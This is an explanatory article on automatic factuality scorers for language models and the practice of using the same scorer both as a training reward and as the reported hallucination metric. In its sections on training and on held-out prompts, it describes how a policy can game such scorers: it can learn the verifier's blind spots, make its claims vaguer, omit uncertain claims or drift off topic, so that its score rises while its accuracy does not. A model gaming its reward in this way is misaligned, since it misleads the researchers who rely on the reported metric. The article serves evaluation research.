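# Factuality scorers used both as training rewards and as hallucination metrics

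## How does an automatic factuality scorer turn an answer into a number?

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes untrue. Since nobody can check millions of answers by hand, researchers have built automatic factuality scorers, which are programs that read an answer and return a number for how factual it is. Many teams now train a model to write answers that score well, then report its higher score on the same scorer as a fall in hallucination. But you can't tell from the score alone whether the answers became truer or just happen to suit the scorer better.

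"Hallucination" here means a claim that a model states as fact and that is false or lacks support in a reliable source. A claim is a single checkable statement, and a short biography can easily contain thirty of them. In practice, most hallucinations under this definition are claims that lack support, not claims shown to be false. When Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people check 320 claims from model answers against Google results, the results confirmed 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 unresolved, nearly all because the search found nothing that settled them. So when a scorer labels a claim "unsupported", it usually means that the search found nothing to confirm it.

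### From an answer to a list of labelled claims

Most scorers for long answers work claim by claim, a design that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call Decompose-Then-Verify. A claim-level scorer runs in four steps:

1. Extraction: a language model splits the answer into claims.
2. Retrieval: a search system fetches evidence for each claim.
3. Verification: a language model reads the claim beside the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
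4. Aggregation: a formula turns the labels into one number.

Three such scorers recur in research on factuality training. The first, FACTSCORE (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks answers by searching the web. Song and colleagues built VeriScore later in 2024 in response to both.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
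| Extraction | Splits every sentence into minimal facts | Splits the same way, rewrites each claim to stand alone, then drops claims it finds irrelevant | Takes only verifiable claims, reading neighbouring sentences for context |
| Retrieval | Passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Google Search, five queries per claim by default | Google Search, the claim itself as the query, up to ten results |
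| Verification | True or false, given the passages | Supported or not, given the results | Supported or unsupported, given the results |
| Aggregation | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Extraction is the untidiest step, and it determines what the later steps count. Min and colleagues split sentences into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported material. VeriScore uses a larger unit, an event or state together with the details of time and place that specify it. Song and colleagues give the example that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. If the year were wrong, the sentence would score two out of three when split into founder, year and place. It would score zero out of one as a single unit, because VeriScore requires support for every part.

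Splitting text finely can also produce claims that overlap or can't be checked. Song and colleagues show both problems in SAFE, which uses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, when it is applied to text other than biographies. From one remark about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best of these, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first gives the model credit for a trivial fact. SAFE also extracted a writer's statement that his grandfather had assembled a television, which a search engine can't confirm. VeriScore is meant to count only verifiable claims, so that a model isn't penalized for including such statements, analogies or advice.

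SAFE is the only one of the three scorers that checks whether a claim is relevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, this check removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One was a castle's construction date, in an answer to a question about especially beautiful castles. VeriScore therefore has no relevance check.

A scorer can confirm only what its retrieval finds. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page mentions this, but FActScore checks only Flaherty's page, which doesn't. Web search fixes this problem, but it returns snippets. Song and colleagues found that VeriScore works well on encyclopaedic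 statements and less well on claims that connect two things no single snippet mentions together, or that sum up a person's achievements. It marks such claims unsupported whether or not they are true.

Searching is also slow. Zhao and colleagues found that scoring one response with SAFE took about 29 minutes and cost 49 cents without parallel processing, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost 2 cents.

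### From labels to a score

Let T be the number of claims that the extractor returns for an answer, and S the number that the verifier labels supported. The formulas are then short:

- precision = S / T
- recall at K = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 when S is 0

FActScore is average precision over the prompts that the model answered, excluding those it declined to answer (abstentions). Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can score higher by abstaining often or by stating fewer facts, and they advised reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts beside the score.

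Recall is meant to fix this. Measuring it properly would require a list of everything a good answer should contain, which nobody has for open questions. Scorers instead use K, a chosen number of supported claims that counts as enough. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a pool of models produced on the same kind of prompt, which was 32 for encyclopaedic questions, 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations.

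Suppose an answer yields ten claims, six of them supported, and K is 20. Precision is 6/10 = 0.6, recall is 6/20 = 0.3, and F1@K is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.4. If K were 10, recall and F1@K would both be 0.6 for the same answer.

As long as S stays below K, the formula reduces to 2S / (T + K), which makes the incentives easier to see. Adding an eleventh claim raises precision on average only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds 0.6, the current precision. It raises F1@K on average if that chance exceeds 0.2, half the current F1@K. A claim with a 25% chance of being supported would therefore lower expected precision but raise expected F1@K. Because the two scores create different incentives, a paper that reports only one gives readers rather little information about the other.

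K can also reverse a ranking. On FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers, K was set to the median of 4 claims. A larger share of GPT-4o's claims were supported (74.7%, against 72.7% for Claude 3 Haiku), but it averaged only 3.4 claims per answer to Haiku's 5.5. Haiku's VeriScore was 77.9 and GPT-4o's was 58.2. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o's were to the point, while Haiku's included more auxiliary information. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether this extra information deserves about 20 more points.

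More recent work keeps the formulas and sometimes renames them. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls precision "factuality" and recall at K "helpfulness". The term "helpfulness" is too strong, because recall at K counts supported claims up to a quota, whether or not they help anyone.

### Graders that read the whole answer

A judge grader is a language model that reads the question and the answer and rates the answer's truthfulness without going through the four steps.

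Early scorers had to be specially trained. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Human graders scored the answers, but the team also trained GPT-judge, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, so that later users wouldn't need human graders. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers marked true or false and about 15,500 model answers with human verdicts. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statements, so even "No comment" passed.

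Today the scorer is usually a language model prompted to grade answers rather than one trained to do so. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to rate each answer from 0 to 10. Its factuality score is the mean rating, and its hallucination rate is the share of answers rated below 5. The same kind of grader can also compare two answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the grader picks the trained model's answer over a reference model's.

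Judge graders are cheap to run and don't depend on anyone's method of counting claims. But unless the prompt supplies evidence, they rely on what the grading model learned in training. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from biographies it had written. Without Wikipedia passages in the prompt, it labeled 90% of the claims true, while human annotators had labeled 58% true. With passages, its figure fell to 65%. Present models have far more factual knowledge than that 2023 model, but a grader can still be wrong about the same facts as the model it grades. Chaduvula and colleagues list this risk of shared failure modes among the limitations of their work.

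### How closely the scorers matched people

Every scorer came with some evidence that its scores agree with human readers' judgments, but that evidence varies a good deal in what was measured and whose writing was used.

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%. This is the gap between the average scores that people and the program gave a system over all its biographies, so it can be small even when they disagree on individual biographies. They tested several versions of the program on three systems, and no version stayed under 2 points on all three. The best version for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 1.4 and 0.4 points on those systems, but by 9.9 on PerplexityAI, which writes with the help of a search engine. A version that used ChatGPT as its verifier was off by 0.8 points on PerplexityAI and by 5.1 and 6.8 on the other two. Min and colleagues recommend running both versions on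 any new model.

Averages can agree even when many single facts are misjudged, because the errors cancel. For single facts, the paper reports how well each version identified the unsupported ones, using F1 (unrelated to F1@K), a score from 0 to 100 that balances misses against false alarms. The version with small average errors on InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored 83 and 71 on those models, and 53 on PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT-based version scored higher on all three, with 88, 80 and 66, but its mistakes were mostly in one direction, accepting unsupported facts. Part of the drop from InstructGPT to PerplexityAI comes from how F1 is calculated, since it tends to be lower when there are fewer unsupported facts to find. Training a model for factuality, if it works, also makes unsupported facts rarer.

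Zhao and colleagues later compared scorers on 786 claims from generated biographies. Three annotators with free use of the internet judged whether each claim was true, and the majority verdict counted as correct. FActScore agreed with that verdict on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84%, and Zhao and colleagues' own scorer, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and the web second, on 89%. FActScore's result is compatible with the small errors in the original FActScore paper. Min's annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, and a program restricted to one Wikipedia page will do worse at judging whether the claim is true. SAFE's 84% is respectable, but it comes from biographies, the genre its extraction prompt was written for. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's original validation used biographies too.

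VeriScore tests claim extraction and verification separately. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's on 120 passages from eight kinds of text and preferred VeriScore's about 93% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt aims for. To save money, the comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of its bad claims. The verification test is more informative. On the 320 human-labelled claims, GPT-4o as verifier reached an F1 of 0.84 overall and 0.73 on unsupported claims. Unsupported claims are the ones that matter for hallucination, and a verifier that is weaker on them will mark some fabrications as supported.

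GPT-judge matched human verdicts on 90 to 96% of answers from models held out of its training, and on 89.5% of answers written by a person. All of those answers were to the TruthfulQA questions it had trained on, so the figures are weak evidence of its accuracy on other questions. Chaduvula and colleagues report that their prompted judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human annotations on a sample of outputs. This suggests that the judge ranks answers roughly as people do, but it could still be too lenient throughout, which could make a hallucination rate defined by a cut-off at 5 too low.

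### How a score gets into training

The language model in training is called the policy, and the reward is the number that the training tries to raise. A factuality scorer can supply the reward directly, or it can pick the examples that the policy learns from. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use VeriScore in three ways that between them cover most of the field. (Later work calls their final method FactGRPO.)

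*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the policy to imitate chosen answers. Chen and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each prompt, scored them, and kept the one with the highest precision as the text to imitate.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model drifts from it. When DPO is used for factuality, the scorer's output determines which answer is marked better. The pairs are usually built before training starts, so the scorer isn't used during training itself.

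*Online reinforcement learning* uses the scorer throughout training. In the common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and each rating is compared with the group's mean. If four answers get rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the last becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the middle two stay about as likely as before. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats many times. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for this, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to run in under five seconds.

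All three procedures select for high scores, which favours answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose ten answers all have a true precision of 0.6, and the scorer's errors scatter evenly around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scorer is right on average across the ten, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 0.75, and the extra 0.15 is entirely error. The policy can't learn anything from random errors, but if the errors have a pattern, such as overrating plausible statements about obscure people, it can learn that pattern, and GRPO gives it thousands of chances to do so. Agreement on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on outputs optimised against the scorer. The validations above used ordinary outputs, except for an unspecified part of the sample behind Chaduvula and colleagues' correlation.

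### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A score can mislead because a label is wrong (a checker error) or because the labels are right but the formula leaves out something that matters (a metric gap).

A checker can reject a true claim or accept an unsupported one. The film missing from Lanny Flaherty's page made a true claim look unsupported. Min and colleagues describe verifiers that accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, though Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect. Better evidence and stronger verifiers reduce such errors.

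Accurate labels don't fix gaps in what the metric measures. Jiang and colleagues note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human would earn perfect precision, with every label correct. Min and colleagues give a subtler example, a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

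Min's human annotators could label a fact "irrelevant" as well as true or false, and the published percentages work out only if irrelevant facts count against the system. The automatic version labels each fact only as true or false, so it doesn't judge relevance directly. It checks facts only against the subject's own Wikipedia page, which gives some protection because off-topic facts rarely appear there. A scorer that searches the whole web lacks that protection.

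Checking labels by hand won't reveal any of this. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that VeriScore agreed with human annotators on 84% of claims in a sample drawn mostly from factuality-trained models, yet the same labels credit claims that have nothing to do with the question. Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both argued against SAFE's relevance check, partly on the grounds that real answers stay on topic, but they had looked at ordinary outputs. In early experiments with a factuality reward, Chen and colleagues saw a model go off topic.

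## How does the same scorer come to be both the reward and the reported metric?

A team that trains a model for factuality has to score answers twice, once to produce the training signal and once to measure whether the training worked. Good scorers are scarce, so teams often use one for both, or use two that have a lot in common. Readers usually can't tell from the metric's name in a results table how much the two scorers share.

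### FactTune: one scorer from start to finish

Much of the later work builds on a recipe from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They trained two of Meta's language models, Llama-1 and Llama-2, in versions with 7 billion parameters, to write short biographies and answer medical questions. Their main method is FactTune-FS, where FS stands for FActScore:

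1. Sample several answers to each training prompt. There were ten biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. Score every answer with FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a small fact-checking model to verify them.
3. Compare all the answers to a prompt in pairs and mark the higher-scoring one as better, dropping ties. Ten answers give 45 pairs and six give 15, so each task yields a little over 13,000 pairs at most.
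4. Fine-tune the model on the sampled answers, then run DPO on the pairs.
5. Have the trained model write about 59 new people and 50 new conditions, and count its correct and incorrect claims with FActScore.

The size of the gap between two scores doesn't matter in step 3. A biography that scores 0.61 beats one that scores 0.60, although FActScore isn't accurate enough to tell them apart. Some of the scorer's mistakes will therefore end up in the training pairs.

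For Llama-2, incorrect claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0 per biography compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The correct share went from 70% to 90% on biographies and from 64% to 78% on medical answers. The program behind these counts is the one that had ranked the training answers. (For the medical answers, Tian and colleagues added a relevance check by GPT-3.5 that the training hadn't used. They also had people check a sample of answers from both tasks.)

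The same paper also describes a variant called FactTune-MC, which ranks the training answers by model confidence, without using Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1 answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group that agree. Tian and colleagues evaluated this variant with FActScore too, and Llama-2's correct share rose to 85% on biographies and 70% on medical answers. So a policy can gain on FActScore even when its training data was ranked without FActScore, although GPT-3.5 extracts the claims in both procedures.

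FactTune-FS still gained more, by about 5 points on biographies and 8 on medical answers. This may be because Wikipedia is a better guide to the truth than a small model's confidence, or because FactTune-FS learned some of FActScore's quirks. It isn't possible to tell which from FActScore's own figures.

### FLAME and FactAlign: scorers with some parts replaced

FactTune trains a model for one task at a time. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to fit factuality into general instruction training, where some requests call for facts and others for an invented story. Their pilot experiment closely followed FactTune. They used FActScore both to choose the DPO pairs and to evaluate the trained model, whose score rose from 37.9 to 41.6 on biographies of people not covered in training.

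For the full method, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, they built a separate scorer for training:

1. A language model sorts the instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't.
2. Supervised fine-tuning uses human-written answers for the instructions that don't need facts, and the model's own answers for those that do. (The pilot had suggested that training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination.) No factuality scorer is involved yet.
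3. The tuned model writes four answers to each new instruction. For the factual ones, one small model splits each answer into claims, another checks every claim against ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the reward is precision.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest precision form a DPO pair, unless their ratings for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale.
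5. DPO runs on 4,211 of these pairs, mixed with 18,603 pairs chosen for instruction-following alone.

Lin and colleagues tested the training scorer on answers in which people had marked the errors. They ranked the answers by the scorer's error count and by the human count, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.34. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about two thirds of all pairs of answers. Taking only the best and worst of four answers should make mistakes less common, but it's still a noisy way to decide which answer is more factual.

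FLAME reports its final results in FActScore. Amatya and colleagues, who list each method's training signal and metric, show that FLAME's training scorer and its reported metric use the same verifier, Inst-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reported metric adds a second check, and the training scorer has its own claim splitter and search system. But if Inst-LLaMA accepts a false claim in training, there is still a good chance that it will accept the claim in the evaluation.

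Not all of FLAME's gain comes from training on the factuality scorer's pairs. Biographies scored 42.3 after standard training and 47.9 after FLAME. Lin and colleagues also tested the new fine-tuning stage followed by ordinary DPO, with no factuality pairs, and that version scored 46.3. So 4.0 of the 5.6 points came without using a factuality scorer in training, and the scorer's pairs added 1.6. On two broader sets of factual instructions, the pairs added more than the new fine-tuning stage did: 4.8 and 3.9 points, compared with a little over 2 on each.

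*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a desirable or undesirable label for each answer instead of preference pairs. Its scorer follows SAFE's main steps. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, writes the search queries and judges each claim against evidence from Wikipedia. An answer is labelled desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Each sentence is also labelled, and counts as desirable only if the scorer finds every claim in it supported. Training combines both kinds of label with general preference data and runs for three rounds, with new prompts and new answers each time.

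An answer must be long to pass the threshold. One with 60 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1@100 is exactly 0.75 and it counts as undesirable. At 80% precision, an answer needs about 71 supported claims to pass.

In their evaluation, Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google search with their Wikipedia index to save money. This made the evaluation nearly identical to the training scorer. Their version's counts correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

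Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 61.7 to 86.5 on F1@100, the measure that had supplied the training labels. The two measures of how often the model is right rose much less. Precision went from 77.4 to 79.6, while the number of claims doubled from 67 to 135. FActScore on biographies, which FactAlign didn't train on directly, went from 57.0 to 59.8. Here too, some of the F1@100 gain didn't need the scorer. After one round, the full recipe had reached 77.1, and training on general preference data alone had reached 68.9.

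### Judges that label the training data and grade the results

When the grader is a judge model, the overlap is easier to miss because the same model can serve as both reward and reported metric under different instructions. F-DPO, a method Chaduvula and colleagues published in January 2026, starts from about 80,000 existing preference pairs, which record the answer that people or models preferred but not whether it was true. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. A language model then writes extra hallucinated answers by adding two or three subtle errors to correct ones. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them.

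It also changes the DPO formula. DPO calculates how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred answer than the frozen original model does:

m = log [π(preferred) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and π_ref is the original model's probability. Training minimises −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and β controls how far the policy may drift from the original model. Normally a pair has less influence as m grows. When the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, F-DPO replaces m with m − 100, so the pair keeps almost its full influence until m is very large. This applies to 20,000 of the 45,000 pairs in the final training set, which gives GPT-4o-mini's labels a great deal of weight.

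GPT-4o-mini then grades the trained models on its 0 to 10 scale. By its grades, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Chaduvula and colleagues also used the labels to balance the mix of held-out test prompts.

The two prompts differ a good deal. The labelling prompt calls for an "extremely strict" judge that counts anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable as hallucinated, while the grading prompt instructs the model not to be harsh and to look for clearly false claims. This difference gives some protection, because a policy that has learned to satisfy one set of instructions won't automatically satisfy the other, but it doesn't protect against gaps in GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. If GPT-4o-mini has the wrong date for a battle, it can label that date as factual in training and then give full marks to an answer that repeats it in the test.

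The scores also depend on what the judge counts as "factuality". Chaduvula and colleagues print an example in which a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO complied and scored 1 out of 10, and the judge's reasons included illegality and bad ethics. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Refusing was the better response, but the 8-point difference has little to do with truth. If GPT-4o-mini used the same broad notion when it labelled the training data, the policy learned to refuse such requests and the evaluation then counted the refusals as factuality.

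Chaduvula and colleagues say F-DPO needs no external verifier during training. This is correct in that GPT-4o-mini had finished labelling before training began. Its labels still shaped the policy, but readers could easily take the claim to mean that no outside grader did.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used different programs for training and evaluation, but the two weren't independent because both were built from HaluEval, a benchmark of question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Half of HaluEval's answers are faithful to a source text, and the other half are fabrications generated by ChatGPT. They fine-tuned a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They also turned HaluEval into 21,000 DPO pairs, with the faithful answer preferred, and trained a very small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on them. They then used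 the classifier to grade the model's answers to 4,500 held-out prompts. The hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7% "as measured by our detector".

DPO had trained the model to write more like HaluEval's faithful answers and less like ChatGPT's invented ones. The classifier measures this same difference, some of which may be style. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from the classifier's input, its F1 on summaries fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so it does use the source there. On question answering, F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that the classifier can recognize invented answers by their implausible names and numbers. That may be true, but a classifier that performs almost as well without the source does little to check answers against it.

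Chundru and Biswas also ran the classifier on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, where its F1 was 0.52 and its accuracy 35%. A program that labeled all 106 test claims as hallucinated would get the same figures, and they confirm that the classifier labeled nearly all of them that way. If it tends to flag any text unlike HaluEval, part of the 85.5% may reflect unfamiliar style, and part of the fall may reflect the model learning to write more like HaluEval. The experiment can't rule this out. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge the problem and call the result a "co-evaluation", not a fully held-out test.

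### What training and evaluation share

A team can also choose different scorers for training and evaluation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces KLCF, a method whose training reward requires no search. The reward compares answers with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and adds the output of a learned truthfulness model. The final evaluation retrieves evidence for each claim, and also measures recall of relevant facts and win rate as decided by a judge. The motive was mainly speed, but the separation also means that the policy isn't trained directly against the checker later used to evaluate it.

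| Method | Training signal | Reported figure | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS | FActScore | FActScore | The whole scorer |
| FLAME's pilot | FActScore | FActScore | The whole scorer |
| FactGRPO | Mainly VeriScore, rebuilt for speed | VeriScore | The scorer's design |
| FactAlign | SAFE's steps with GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia | SAFE with GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia | Nearly the whole scorer |
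| FLAME | Own splitter and search, Inst-LLaMA as verifier | FActScore with Inst-LLaMA and a second check | The pipeline's design, the verifier and Wikipedia |
| F-DPO | GPT-4o-mini with a strict prompt | GPT-4o-mini with a lenient prompt | The judge model |
| FactTune-MC | Model confidence in each claim | FActScore | The claim extractor |
| HaluEval generator | HaluEval preference pairs | Classifier trained on HaluEval | The source of the examples |
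| KLCF | Prepared checklist and truthfulness model | Retrieval-based checks, judge win rate | No scorer, by design |

Of the parts in the last column, the verifier or judge is the most worrying to share, because it can accept the same false claim in both training and testing. Sharing an evidence source does less damage. If Wikipedia lacks a true fact, both scorers will penalise that fact and the policy will drift towards well-documented subjects, but the gap doesn't make false claims count as supported. A shared extractor can repeat its counting errors, for instance by crediting one fact twice when it is worded slightly differently.

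Outsiders can't always measure the overlap between the training scorer and the metric. According to Amatya and colleagues, FactAlign's scoring pipeline is public, but FLAME's code and reward models aren't. Without the reward models, nobody else can check how often FLAME's training scorer and its metric make the same mistakes on the same answers.

### Why researchers do this

The usual explanation is the cost of human fact-checking. Min and colleagues put the cost of checking one generated biography by hand at about $4, and Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes of a professional fact-checker's time. At those rates, checking FactTune's 2,960 training biographies by hand would have cost nearly $12,000 and taken about 440 hours. FactAlign samples new answers for every round, so each round would add to the cost. Huang and Chen estimate that one full automatic evaluation run cost them $25.

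This is a good reason to train on an automatic scorer, but a weaker reason to report results only on that scorer, because test sets are much smaller than training sets. Checking FactTune's 59 test biographies by hand would cost about $240 per model, and checking FLAME's 183 would cost about $730. Longer answers would cost more, and checking every model isn't feasible in a paper that compares ten variants. But checking the starting and final models would have been affordable for most of these projects.

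There are also few alternatives. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check a result by comparing a final number or running tests. Chen and colleagues argue that neither such rules nor a judge working alone can reliably assess the factuality of a long answer. That leaves claim-level scorers, which were built as metrics. A team that uses the best metric it can find as a reward then has no better one for evaluation.

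Using a familiar metric also makes papers somewhat easier to compare. FLAME's test used the same 183 people as the original FActScore work, and Huang and Chen reported FActScore beside F1@100. But Amatya and colleagues compared five methods and found no base model or evaluation dataset that all five papers had used. Papers that report FActScore also run it with different verifiers, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

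### What held-out prompts can and can't rule out

There is a reasonable case for using the same scorer as both reward and metric. If a metric measures the right thing, raising it is the purpose of training. It is accepted practice to train a model on arithmetic with an answer checker and then test it on new problems with the same checker. All the methods above also test on prompts that weren't in the training data. FactTune's 59 test people don't appear among its 296 training people, so the policy can't have scored well by memorising sentences about them that the scorer had approved.

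Huang and Chen trained with factuality labels from 19 of their 38 topics and tested on all 38. Adding these labels to general preference data raised F1@100 by 7 points on the topics seen in training and by 4 points on the others. More than half of the gain carried over to the unseen topics, which is good evidence that the policy had learned something general.

Training on high-scoring texts doesn't guarantee a high score either. In FLAME's pilot, biographies written with the help of a search system had a FActScore of 55.4, far above the model's own score. When Lin and colleagues used them as the preferred answers in DPO, the trained model scored only 23.5. This result suggests that high-scoring texts don't share a trick that is easy to copy.

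Testing on held-out prompts can't show whether a policy has become more accurate or has learned to make errors the verifier misses, because either change carries over to new prompts. Suppose a policy writes biographies with ten claims, six true and four false, and the verifier accepts every true claim. At first the false claims are exact dates, and the verifier catches nine in ten of them, so the average score is 0.64. During training, the policy shifts its errors towards plausible remarks about a person's nationality or reputation, and the verifier catches only half of these. The score rises to 0.80, although still only six claims in ten are true. It will rise just as much for people the policy has never written about, because the habit doesn't depend on whom the biography describes.

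Testing on new prompts also doesn't make a claim-level scorer penalize the kinds of omissions it didn't penalize in training. Such scorers grade only the claims a model makes, as *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out.

Tian and colleagues noticed some changes of this kind in FactTune's output. The sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the FactTune-FS version of Llama-1 as less conversational than the ordinary fine-tuned model on 31 of 40 questions. Simpler sentences may well suit some readers, and out-of-order biographies probably don't, but FActScore doesn't reward or penalize either change.

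## How can shorter, vaguer or withheld answers raise the score?

A model that has learned no new facts can still raise its factuality score by leaving out uncertain claims, wording them less precisely, or declining to answer. Any of these may be the right thing to do, but results tables rarely show how much of a gain came from them.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Five are 95% likely to be true, such as a person's nationality, and five are 50% likely, such as exact dates. If we treat expected counts as actual counts and assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, S is 7.25 and precision is 0.725. The table compares this answer with two edited versions. One leaves out the five uncertain claims, and the other makes each of them vaguer until it is 95% likely to be true, for instance by giving a decade instead of a date.

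| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims as written | 7.25 | 10 | 0.725 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Uncertain five left out | 4.75 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Uncertain five blurred | 9.5 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

### Leaving claims out

Leaving out the uncertain claims raises precision a lot. F1@20 falls because the shorter answer is further from the quota of 20 supported claims. F1@5 rises because the full answer had met the quota of five, and its extra claims only lowered precision. In this example, the full answer scores higher only if K is above about 6.3, so how well F1@K discourages short answers depends on who chose K and how.

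A K of 5 is plausible, even for biographies. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies several times, each time setting K to the median claim count of a different pool of models, and K ranged from 5 to 29. The lowest value came from a pool that included five variants of FAITH, a method whose answers shrink to about one word. Adding terse models to the pool thus lowers the quota for every model. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.44 at the lowest K and 0.33 at the highest.

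Withholding answers lowers F1@K sharply when K is large. Luo and colleagues tested a baseline that abstains when it is likely to be wrong, and Qwen3-8B's average F1@K over five benchmarks fell from 65.6 to 30.2. F1@K is meant to penalize withholding, but it may penalize it too much. A model that declines to write about a person it doesn't know scores 0, while one that makes 20 claims and happens to get four right scores 0.2 at a K of 20.

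### Making claims vaguer

The blurred answer in the table has the same precision as the short one and the highest F1 at both values of K. Recall at K is based on counts, so "born in the 1940s" counts as much as an exact date of birth. It therefore penalises omission but not vagueness. A policy trained on F1@20 would score higher by removing the specifics from an uncertain sentence than by deleting it.

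A policy can learn to be vague without anyone intending it. Suppose two sampled biographies are identical except that one gives the wrong year of birth and the other gives the right decade. The second scores higher, and DPO makes its wording more likely. With a perfect verifier, a precise claim can't outscore a vaguer version of itself, because the vaguer version is true whenever the precise one is. Over thousands of pairs, these comparisons therefore push the policy toward vaguer wording.

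The extraction step gives some protection. VeriScore should skip an unverifiable remark such as "she had an interesting career", and the remark then counts as an omission. But a decade, a country or "several awards" can all be verified. (Taken far enough, blurring turns into padding with trivial claims.)

Both edits can end up in training data together, as in Luo and colleagues' own method. They had GPT-5 rewrite model answers so that content from unreliable reasoning steps was "either suppressed or attenuated", meaning left out or toned down. On 1,000 samples, the rewriting raised VeriScore precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Training on such answers then raised Qwen3-8B's average F1@K from 65.6 to 69.1. They report that informativeness didn't suffer, but recall at K wouldn't reflect the lost detail if a model had replaced dates with decades.

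### Declining to answer

Refusing to answer is the extreme case, and designers of factuality tests have long known about it. TruthfulQA counts even "No comment" as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

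Some later methods put an explicit price on refusing. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reward has three parts:

- +1 if the output has the required format, and −1 if it doesn't
- +2 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal
- the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports, between 0 and 1

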